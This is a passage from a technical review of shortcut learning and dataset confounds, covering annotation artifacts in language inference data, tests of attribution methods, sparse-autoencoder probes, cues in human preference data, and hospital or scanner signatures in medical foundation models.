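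Zhou, Huang and Li applied five interpretability methods to three genomic foundation models that predict where transcription factors bind. The methods often disagreed when ranking the bases of the same sequence by importance. No pair had an average correlation above 0.373, and even the most similar pair overlapped by less than half in their top 20 bases.

The comparison with known binding sites is more relevant to confounds. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, every method usually found at least part of the site. The researchers also chose SP1 and TBP because their binding sites lie in DNA with an unusual base composition. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, so a model could predict its binding fairly well from the share of those bases without learning the motif. For both SP1 and TBP, all five methods almost always highlighted places outside the true site.

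Zhou, Huang and Li treat this as a failure of the explanations, but the explanations could also be accurate, since they should not highlight the motif if the model uses composition as a shortcut. The researchers tried to distinguish these possibilities by masking the highest-ranked bases first and recording how quickly the prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP, it hardly changed with any method's ranking. They conclude that no method had found what the models use, but the result would be the same if the models used a cue spread over the whole sequence, because masking a few bases would leave most of it intact. Changing the composition while keeping the motif, and vice versa, would distinguish the two possibilities more directly.

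Their recommendations include using at least three different methods, comparing each with random scores, reporting results for all test sequences instead of selected examples, and masking the important bases to see whether the prediction changes. ChromBPNet's developers relied mainly on one attribution method, but they met the other aims by searching for motifs across 30,000 regions, inserting those motifs into random sequences, and comparing two experiments. Agreement between several methods would have been less informative. Every method could have correctly highlighted the Tn5 motif in the uncorrected network, and a biologist who did not know Tn5's sequence preferences could still have mistaken it for a transcription factor's motif.

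## Case studies: annotation artifacts in language data

Anyone who knows English can read an English-language classifier's training data, whereas DNA can't be read this way and X-rays can be only partly. Researchers found the best-known artifacts in language data by counting words, withholding part of the input and editing sentences. They analyzed models' internals later, and mostly examined cues that were already known.

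### A label that leaks from one sentence

Most of this work concerns *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build large data sets such as SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave premises to paid online crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

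*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker's entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds that the woman is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradictory one is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

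Each of these hypotheses drops a detail, adds a purpose, or inserts a "not". Workers probably reused these easy changes to save time. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample answers included "animals outdoors" for two dogs in a field and "to catch a stick" for some running puppies.

To find the words that give a label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

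PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is zero if knowing the word does not change the probability of the label. Suppose that a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but nine in ten of those that contain "nobody" are. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.7, and the PMI is its natural log, about 1. In the real data, "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, while "outdoors" and "animal" were associated with entailment. Length also predicted the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

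Given only the hypothesis, a simple text classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 52 to 54%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. Gururangan and colleagues note that Poliak and colleagues concurrently found similar biases in several inference data sets.

Using language models instead of crowd workers does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share patterns that differ from those in human writing. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*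 (2026) still finds the old cues in crowd-written data. Its hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, and the top cues for them were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that the cue is in the data, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into *Easy* examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and *Hard* ones, which it got wrong, and tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best model was 86.5% accurate on SNLI overall, 93.4% on Easy examples and 72.7% on Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

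The gap may also exist because the Hard examples include a disproportionate number of mislabelled or ambiguous pairs, which any model would struggle with. A model that relied only on the hypothesis-only classifier's cues would get almost none of the Hard examples right, so the model's score of 72.7% means it used the premise a good deal. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use the one-sentence cues, even when the training data contain them.

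Deleting the Easy examples is not a reliable fix. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. Some Easy examples also teach real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels.

### Cues that involve both sentences

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect a cue that lies in the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. Crowd workers often write an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so a model may learn to predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested three versions of this rule in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

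| Rule: the hypothesis is true if it is... | Example where the rule fails | MultiNLI training pairs that fit the rule | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

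The first row includes the pairs in the second, and the second includes those in the third. A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. The model could handle those by adding a rule about negation while keeping the rule about overlap.

McCoy and colleagues used sentence templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 test pairs in which each rule gives the right answer half the time. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time. All four scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer, but when it didn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%.

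BERT's accuracy was 49% on examples about clauses that follow "if" or a similar word, but 0% on pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The same version of BERT had done well on a separate test of subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT could therefore represent the information it needed for these pairs, but the classifier built on it did not use that information.

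These results fit the overlap rules very well, but a model that answered "entailment" whenever a sentence looked unfamiliar would produce much the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues made that explanation less likely by choosing verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set. They also found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, which suggests that gaps in MultiNLI partly caused them.

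### An argument test with the arguments removed

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a suspiciously high score by BERT. In the task, the model reads a claim and a reason and picks the unstated assumption, or *warrant*, that connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training, even though the task depends on world knowledge that nobody had supplied.

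The word "not" was the strongest cue Niven and Kao found. In 64% of the examples, exactly one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. A model that followed this cue where it could and guessed on the rest would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 57%. On the test examples alone, the same calculation gives only 52%. BERT must have had other ways of reaching its score, and Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

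BERT's best run on the warrants alone, without claim or reason, scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the whole 77%. That sum is unreliable because it compares only the best of 20 runs. The median was 68% with the warrants alone and 57% with the reason added, so adding the reason lowered accuracy in a typical run.

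Their other test is much more convincing. They negated each claim, which makes the other warrant the correct one, and added these new examples to the originals. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the same reason now needs the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so a model that looks only at the warrants scores 50%, whatever cues it uses. BERT's best run scored 53%, and its median was 50%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The finding applies to BERT trained on 1,210 examples and doesn't show what today's far larger models can do.

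Their mirrored test is closely related to a *contrast set*, which researchers make by slightly editing real test examples so that the right answer to each changes. In the bamboo example, they could keep the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money and change the premise so that she is giving the sticks away. The label changes from contradiction to entailment, but a model that relies on "not" gives the same answer both times. If a pair counts only when the model gets both versions right, any model that reads only the hypothesis scores zero on pairs where the hypothesis stays the same.

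McCoy and colleagues had to think of the overlap rules before they could write the HANS templates that break them. The writer of a contrast set only has to edit an example so that its correct answer changes, and the new example then exposes a model's reliance on any cue the edit left in place.

### Why behavioural tests came first

Text is easy to edit, and the edited version is still ordinary text. A negated claim has none of the unnatural edges that DeGrave and colleagues had to control for when they swapped markers between X-rays. An English speaker can also see immediately that the right answer has changed, whereas it is hard to edit an X-ray so that the correct diagnosis becomes pneumonia.

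The artifacts are also easy to recognise. Most people can interpret a word count that links "nobody" with contradiction, because they can guess how a hurried worker would contradict a sentence. Inference data are also convenient because each input has two parts, so researchers can simply withhold one.

Lee and colleagues point out that researchers found these shortcuts through trial and error, and they hope that reliable interpretability methods could identify such reasoning without special test sets. Later studies have not yet fulfilled that hope for inference data, because the researchers already knew which cues to look for.

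### Tracing overlap back to the training data

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov asked whether the overlap rule would show up in the training examples that most affect a prediction. They trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs labeled entailment or non-entailment, and computed influence scores for 30 HANS examples.

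The theory behind influence functions does not strictly apply to a network like BERT, so Han and colleagues checked the influence scores by retraining the model. When they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction, the model's confidence in it fell by 11.6 points on average. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1 points.

In one test pair, the premise was a passive sentence meaning that the secretary had encouraged the manager, and the hypothesis was the active version. BERT correctly predicted "entailment". One of the training examples that most supported this prediction had "Because you're having fun." as both its premise and its hypothesis. Other influential examples, both supporting and opposing the prediction, also had many of the same words in the premise and hypothesis.

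To measure this pattern, the researchers fitted a curve to the whole training set for each test example:

overlap ≈ a × influence² + b × influence + c

Overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. A positive value of *a* means overlap is highest among the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction. The average *a* was 0.0033 both for HANS examples that BERT labelled as entailment and for those it labelled as non-entailment, compared with 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI examples. Han and colleagues infer that the model detected the overlap even when it predicted non-entailment, and that it relied on overlap less in natural text.

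This goes beyond HANS, which measures only the overall pattern of answers. But the same numbers would arise if influential training examples simply tend to resemble the test example. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the training examples most similar to it will also have a lot of overlap, whether or not overlap decided the answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploited it.

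They also compared influence scores with heat maps that score each word. The two methods largely agreed in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a film review is positive, but not in natural language inference. Word scores are poorly suited to detecting overlap because it is a relation between two sentences, not a property of any single word. Influence scores can reveal overlap, but they were slow to compute. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test example took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

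### Heat maps and planted words

If a shortcut consists of particular words, a heat map should highlight them, but different methods of making heat maps often highlight different words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review sentence in which one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest and a fourth put it in the middle. Nobody can tell which method is right without knowing what the model used.

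Bastings and colleagues therefore added their own shortcuts. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data, inserted them into copies of real examples, and labeled each copy according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a harder version, both tokens were present and their order determined the label. In a third version, a token determined the label only if another special token was also present. The altered copies made each training set 20% larger.

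Before testing any heat maps, the researchers confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test examples in which only the planted tokens determined the label, these models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On the ordinary test sets, the shortcut models lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy, so a developer checking only those sets would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

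The researchers then measured *precision*, the share of the planted tokens that appeared at the top of a method's ranking. They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. These are the results for short film reviews:

| Attribution method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
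| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. It was the most consistent of the four methods here, but not the best for BERT. The plain gradient was almost perfect for BERT, although other researchers had called it unsuitable because it cannot show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. For the LSTM, it found only about half of the ordered pair.

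Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, which researchers have to reduce to one score. Using the gradient's magnitude as the score gave a precision of 0.99 for BERT with one planted token, while averaging the numbers gave 0.41 to 0.43. The precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.29 to 0.71 when the baseline was BERT's mask token instead of zeros. Another team had looked for single-token shortcuts in the same film reviews and found them only 12 to 13% of the time, a low rate that Bastings and colleagues attribute to averaging.

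A clean heat map is therefore weak evidence that a text classifier is sound, unless someone has shown that the method works for that kind of model and shortcut. The protocol can test this, but its planted tokens were easier to learn than most real artifacts. They always predicted the label and never appeared in ordinary text, whereas "not" is a common word that predicts contradiction only some of the time. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

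### Removing a cue without balanced data

The usual ways of removing a shortcut require examples in which the cue and the label disagree. Sometimes there are none, as when every COVID-19 X-ray comes from one source and every other X-ray from another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT for this situation. A person looks through the features a classifier uses and switches off those that should not matter.

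In one demonstration, a classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses based on short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, though it is not a technical confound.

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the model's activations as features. They used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They then read the passages that activated each feature most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of these features, including some that promote words associated with women, to be irrelevant to a person's profession, and ablated those 55.

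The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a gender score of 50% means the classifier's answers no longer follow gender.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
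| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data, although the repair used no balanced data. This depended on having features the researchers could interpret. When they tried the method on individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to select 55 neurons for removal, accuracy for profession reached only 75.5%.

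The experiment by Marks and colleagues is better evidence that interpretability can help repair a shortcut than that it can help discover one. They had built the data set so that gender would be the shortcut, and they themselves judged the features. Gendered words are also easy to recognise, while a feature that responds to a scanner's contrast settings might look much like one that responds to disease. The autoencoders missed 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations, so part of a cue could have gone undetected. A developer could also have tested for this particular shortcut by swapping the pronouns in a few biographies and checking whether the predicted profession changed.

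### Sparse autoencoders and flawed data sets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether a simpler method would have found the same thing, a comparison that such demonstrations often lack. They collected 113 classification data sets, ran the texts through the language model Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes on its activations at the last token of each text. Some probes used sparse autoencoder features and others used the activations directly.

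Two data sets had flaws. In one, the task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. This difference is a technical confound because it comes from how somebody prepared the files.

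The other flaw was in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Mistakes by the language models may explain some of the difference.

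In both cases, the researchers noticed the problem with a sparse autoencoder and then found that logistic regression on the activations would have revealed it too. They applied the regression for ChatGPT text to 2.8 million tokens of other writing, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The regression for CoLA picked out mislabelled sentences much as the autoencoder feature had. Counting the last characters in each class would have been enough to find the full stops, without using a neural network.

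The autoencoder had some advantages. On the CoLA sentences whose labels the language models had rejected, the single feature matched the corrected labels more often than the regression did. Public databases already describe many features, which saves work. Separate features can also reveal several cues that a regression combines into one score. But adding autoencoder probes to the ordinary ones did not improve average accuracy, whether the researchers had plenty of data, little data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels.

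Their experiments also include a drop in performance that resembles the effect of a shortcut but has another cause. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was relevant to the task but responded only to the English phrase. Removing features that a language model had judged spurious raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task, far too little to explain the drop.

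### Length and formatting in human preferences

Annotation artifacts now matter beyond sentence pairs because companies train chatbots on human judgements. In a typical *preference data set*, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick longer answers, the chatbot may learn to be wordy.

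*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) notes that the length of an answer is often the most important feature in standard reward models. Researchers established this by measuring length directly, which is easier than finding cues that nobody has thought to measure.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to search for such cues in seven preference data sets. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted one text embedding from the other, and they trained an autoencoder to represent each difference with about four active features out of 32. A language model described each feature from five pairs that strongly activated it, and the researchers kept only descriptions that also matched the feature on new pairs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for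 length.

Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullets lowered that chance by 48 percentage points. Together, the features captured about two thirds of the predictive signal that a reward model found. The method identified more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier approach that asked a language model to propose explanations.

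It is hard to say which of these preferences are artifacts. Many readers find a list easier to use, and a label that reflects this is correct. But formatting is a confound if annotators chose the list because it looked more thorough at a glance. Some annotators prefer paragraphs, including an estimated 18% of those in Community Alignment.

A stronger candidate for an artifact is a 34-point penalty for answers in Community Alignment that emphasise sustainability. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the penalty. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The data set's creators had told a language model to write answers reflecting diverse values, which may be why the subject appeared where it was irrelevant. A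 reward model trained on this data could learn to penalise answers about sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The autoencoder in this study analysed a separate model's embeddings of the answers, so its features describe the data and not what any reward model has learned. One experiment connected a feature to a reward model's behaviour. LMArena's voters strongly disliked refusals, even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other scores hardly changed.

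The voters' dislike of refusals is a real preference, though an unwelcome one, not a technical artifact. To test for an effect of formatting, a developer can write the same answer in bullet points and in paragraphs and compare the reward model's scores.

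## Measurements inside pretrained medical models: scanner and laboratory signatures

Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently, so a microscope slide of a tumour carries a signature of the hospital that supplied it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues showed that neural networks can easily tell which site submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, even after software has adjusted the colours to make them more alike. Survival and mutation rates also varied between the sites, so a model could predict a patient's survival or mutations partly by recognising the site.

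Ordinary cross-validation hides a model's reliance on recognising the hospital. Researchers divide the slides at random into groups, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. Slides from the same hospital end up in both training and test sets, so recognising the hospital helps on the test slides too. In *site-preserved cross-validation*, all of a hospital's slides go into the same fold, so the model is never tested on a hospital it saw in training.

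Keeping the folds comparable is difficult. Suppose four hospitals supply 100 slides each, and a mutation is present in 80% of the slides from two of them and 20% of the slides from the other two. If the two high-rate hospitals share a fold, a model trained on the other fold has a mutation rate of 20% in its training data and 80% in its test data. Pairing each high-rate hospital with a low-rate one gives both folds a rate of 50%. With dozens of hospitals there are too many allocations to compare by hand, so Howard and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose one that balanced the outcomes.

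This lets researchers run a kind of external test on data they already have. Like any external test, it misses confounds that all the hospitals share. It also does not help when each diagnosis in a data set comes from a single source, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

### The medical centre in pathology embeddings

Site-preserved cross-validation tests a classifier that somebody has already designed. The hospital signature can also be measured earlier, in the embeddings that a foundation model supplies to many classifiers. This is what de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, set out to do with ten publicly available models. They took 2,000 small patches of tissue from slides in the Atlas, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar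 embeddings, and computed

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all the patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A neighbour that matches on both goes into both counts. De Jong and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the centre from the embeddings and another to predict the cancer type. These are the results for four of the models:

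| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for centre | Accuracy for cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 95.6% | 71.3% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |

Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1. Its neighbours share a cancer type somewhat more often than a centre, but a linear classifier can still identify the centre almost every time, so an index above 1 doesn't mean the hospital signature has gone.

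The index is also hard to interpret on its own, because it shows which of two signals has more influence on similarity but not how strong either is. With five centres and five cancer types in similar numbers, an embedding of random numbers would score close to 1, because about a fifth of the neighbours would match on each. Patches from the same slide share both a centre and a cancer type, which also pulls the ratio towards 1.

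To see whether the centre affects predictions, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours and examined the mistakes. They looked at breast and colon cancer, which had data from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and for the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95%.

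This is good evidence that the signature misleads a nearest-neighbour classifier, which depends on whatever makes two embeddings similar. A linear classifier can learn to ignore the centre, but De Jong and colleagues found that it was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour method got wrong for centre-related reasons. Patches that are difficult for any classifier would produce the same overlap. The models that predicted cancer type best also tended to predict the centre best, so the researchers wondered whether accuracy on cancer type depends on information about the centre. It may, but a more detailed embedding would improve both predictions anyway.

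Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). Their public benchmark, PathoROB, has about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from there as normal.

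The benchmark uses a revised robustness index, on which 1 would be full robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, with a correlation of 0.69 between a model's robustness and the size of its training data. Kömen and colleagues also combined stain normalisation of the images with batch-effect correction of the embeddings, but performance still dropped from one centre to another.

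Retraining the foundation model itself seems to change the index more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training raised the index of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9. Agreement in tissue class between neighbouring patches changed comparatively little. These scores describe the models' embeddings, so a higher index does not guarantee that a particular diagnostic classifier will be more accurate at a new hospital.

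A classifier can still do well when its embeddings contain a strong scanner or laboratory signature. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on sarcomas, a rare and diverse group of tumours, using different stains and scanners. Several foundation models, including a version of Virchow, performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

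### The scanning site in brain embeddings

Foundation models for brain scans have the same problem, and their disease signal is much weaker. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied two models of functional MRI, which records changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. BrainLM learned by filling in hidden parts of recordings, and SwiFT learned by comparing recordings with one another. One of the data sets, ADHD-200, contains scans of children and adolescents with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

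Tao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict either the scanning site or the diagnosis from the embeddings. They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that aligns the average and spread of each number in the embeddings across sites, and repeated the test.

| Embeddings and classifier | Site | Site after ComBat | Diagnosis | Diagnosis after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 94.3% | 28.5% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
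| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear | 89.5% | 25.4% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

The accuracies for diagnosis are even less impressive than they look. Of the 760 participants, 488 did not have the disorder, so a classifier that labeled everyone healthy would be right 64% of the time. The proportion of patients also varied widely between the nine groups of scans that the study treats as sites, and two sites had no patients. Predicting the most common diagnosis at each site would be right for 67% of the participants. BrainLM's embeddings did hardly any better, reaching 67.5% at best.

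ComBat reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the site to roughly the 28% achieved by always guessing the largest site. A nonlinear classifier still identified the site more than half the time, so the linear result alone would have wrongly suggested that the site information was gone. The correction left prediction of the diagnosis essentially unaffected for BrainLM, but with SwiFT and a linear classifier the accuracy fell by ten points, although Tao and colleagues describe the prediction as essentially unaffected. ComBat may have removed either a shortcut or real signs of the disorder that happened to differ between sites.

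The researchers also deliberately built a confounded data set, taking all the healthy participants from one site and all the patients from another. A classifier using SwiFT's embeddings reached 100% accuracy on it, whichever site supplied the patients. When trained and tested within a single site, the classifier reached 77% at one and 72% at the other, about what it would have scored by calling everyone healthy (72% and 73%). The perfect score on the confounded data therefore comes almost entirely from differences between the sites.

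Site effects can mislead interpretability research too. Tao and colleagues used BrainLM's embeddings to predict the strength of activity in each brain region, and explained 28.5% of its variation. After correcting for site differences with ComBat, they explained only 11.5%. For the connections between regions, the figure fell from 17.9% to 0.4%. Without this correction, a researcher might have reported that BrainLM represents how brain regions work together, when the probe was mostly picking up differences between scanners.

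### Finding scanner features and masking them

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) isolated the scanner signature in a few features, a developer could switch those off and keep the rest. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *EXPOSE*, where they wanted to predict from a small spot of tissue whether prostate cancer would return within five years of surgery.

Unlike most studies of scanner effects, this study used paired images of 8,141 tissue samples from two scanners, A and B, aligned so that each pair showed the same tissue. A consistent difference between the two sets therefore cannot come from the patients, so a feature that separates them is very likely technical.

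Witte and colleagues passed the images through H0-mini, a pathology foundation model that describes each patch with 768 numbers, and trained an SAE to rewrite these as 3,840 features. They averaged the features over each tissue spot and trained a linear classifier to tell scanner A from scanner B. The sign of a feature's weight shows which scanner it indicates (positive for B, negative for A), and the size shows how strongly. Finally, they set a chosen number of the highest-ranked features to zero and trained another linear classifier to predict relapse, using only images from scanner A.

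Masking the 256 features with the most positive weights raised the AUROC on the validation images from 0.7145 to 0.7159 for scanner A and from about 0.7097 to 0.7130 for scanner B. These gains are tiny, and the same images were used to choose between ways of ranking the features.

The test results include four more sets of images that were not used in training, with tissue prepared and digitised by other methods.

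| Test images | Original embeddings | SAE, nothing masked | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners A and B, mean | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| New set "spot" | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| New set "thin" | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| New set "thick" | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| New set "long" | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Mean of the four new sets | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

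On the two familiar scanners, most of the improvement came from using the SAE without masking any features. On the new sets, masking 256 features left the average slightly below that of the original embeddings. Only removing 3,500 features, more than nine tenths of the total, raised the average, from 0.614 to 0.622.

Witte and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.028 to 0.036 for these averages, several times the size of the gain. These mostly reflect differences among the four sets, so they are a poor guide to whether the gain is real. Comparing the methods on each set separately is more useful. Masking 3,500 features improved results on three sets, by 0.010 to 0.024, and worsened them on the fourth, by 0.019.

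It is also unclear why masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features helped. The ranking starts with the features that most strongly indicate scanner B. If it continues in order to those that most strongly indicate scanner A, the 340 remaining features are the clearest signs of scanner A. The relapse classifier learned from scanner A's images, and the four new sets are variations on the same standard procedure, so the gain may have little to do with removing scanner information. A classifier with 340 inputs is also less likely to overfit than one with 3,840, whichever inputs they are. Masking 3,500 features at random and measuring relapse prediction again would help to distinguish these explanations.

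Witte and colleagues used random masking as a control when they measured whether a sample's neighbours in the embedding shared its relapse outcome or its scanner. Their measure was a version of the robustness index that corrects for the number of categories. Masking the features that the scanner classifier ranked highest consistently shifted the balance towards the outcome, while masking random features hardly changed it until about 1,000 were masked. So the method finds features that carry scanner information, but the evidence that removing them makes the relapse classifier more reliable is much weaker.

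The images that most strongly activated a scanner feature did not explain it. They tended to show the same tissue structures on both scanners, although some features also responded to the empty background. Without the aligned pairs, a pathologist would have had little reason to suspect most of these features.

### Switching off tissue folds

Tissue folds are much easier to recognise. They form when a thin section creases on the glass, and they look like dark bands. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026) includes them in a large catalogue of features called PICASSO. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained an SAE on Virchow2's embeddings of more than 120 million patches from 32 types of cancer. The SAE has 40,960 features and uses 30 for each patch, which is enough to reconstruct over 80% of the variation in the embeddings.

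To interpret features, they trained an image generator to turn embeddings back into pictures of tissue. They could then increase one feature, hold the others fixed, and show two pathologists how the picture changed. This is more informative than showing patches that strongly activate the feature, because those patches usually have many things in common.

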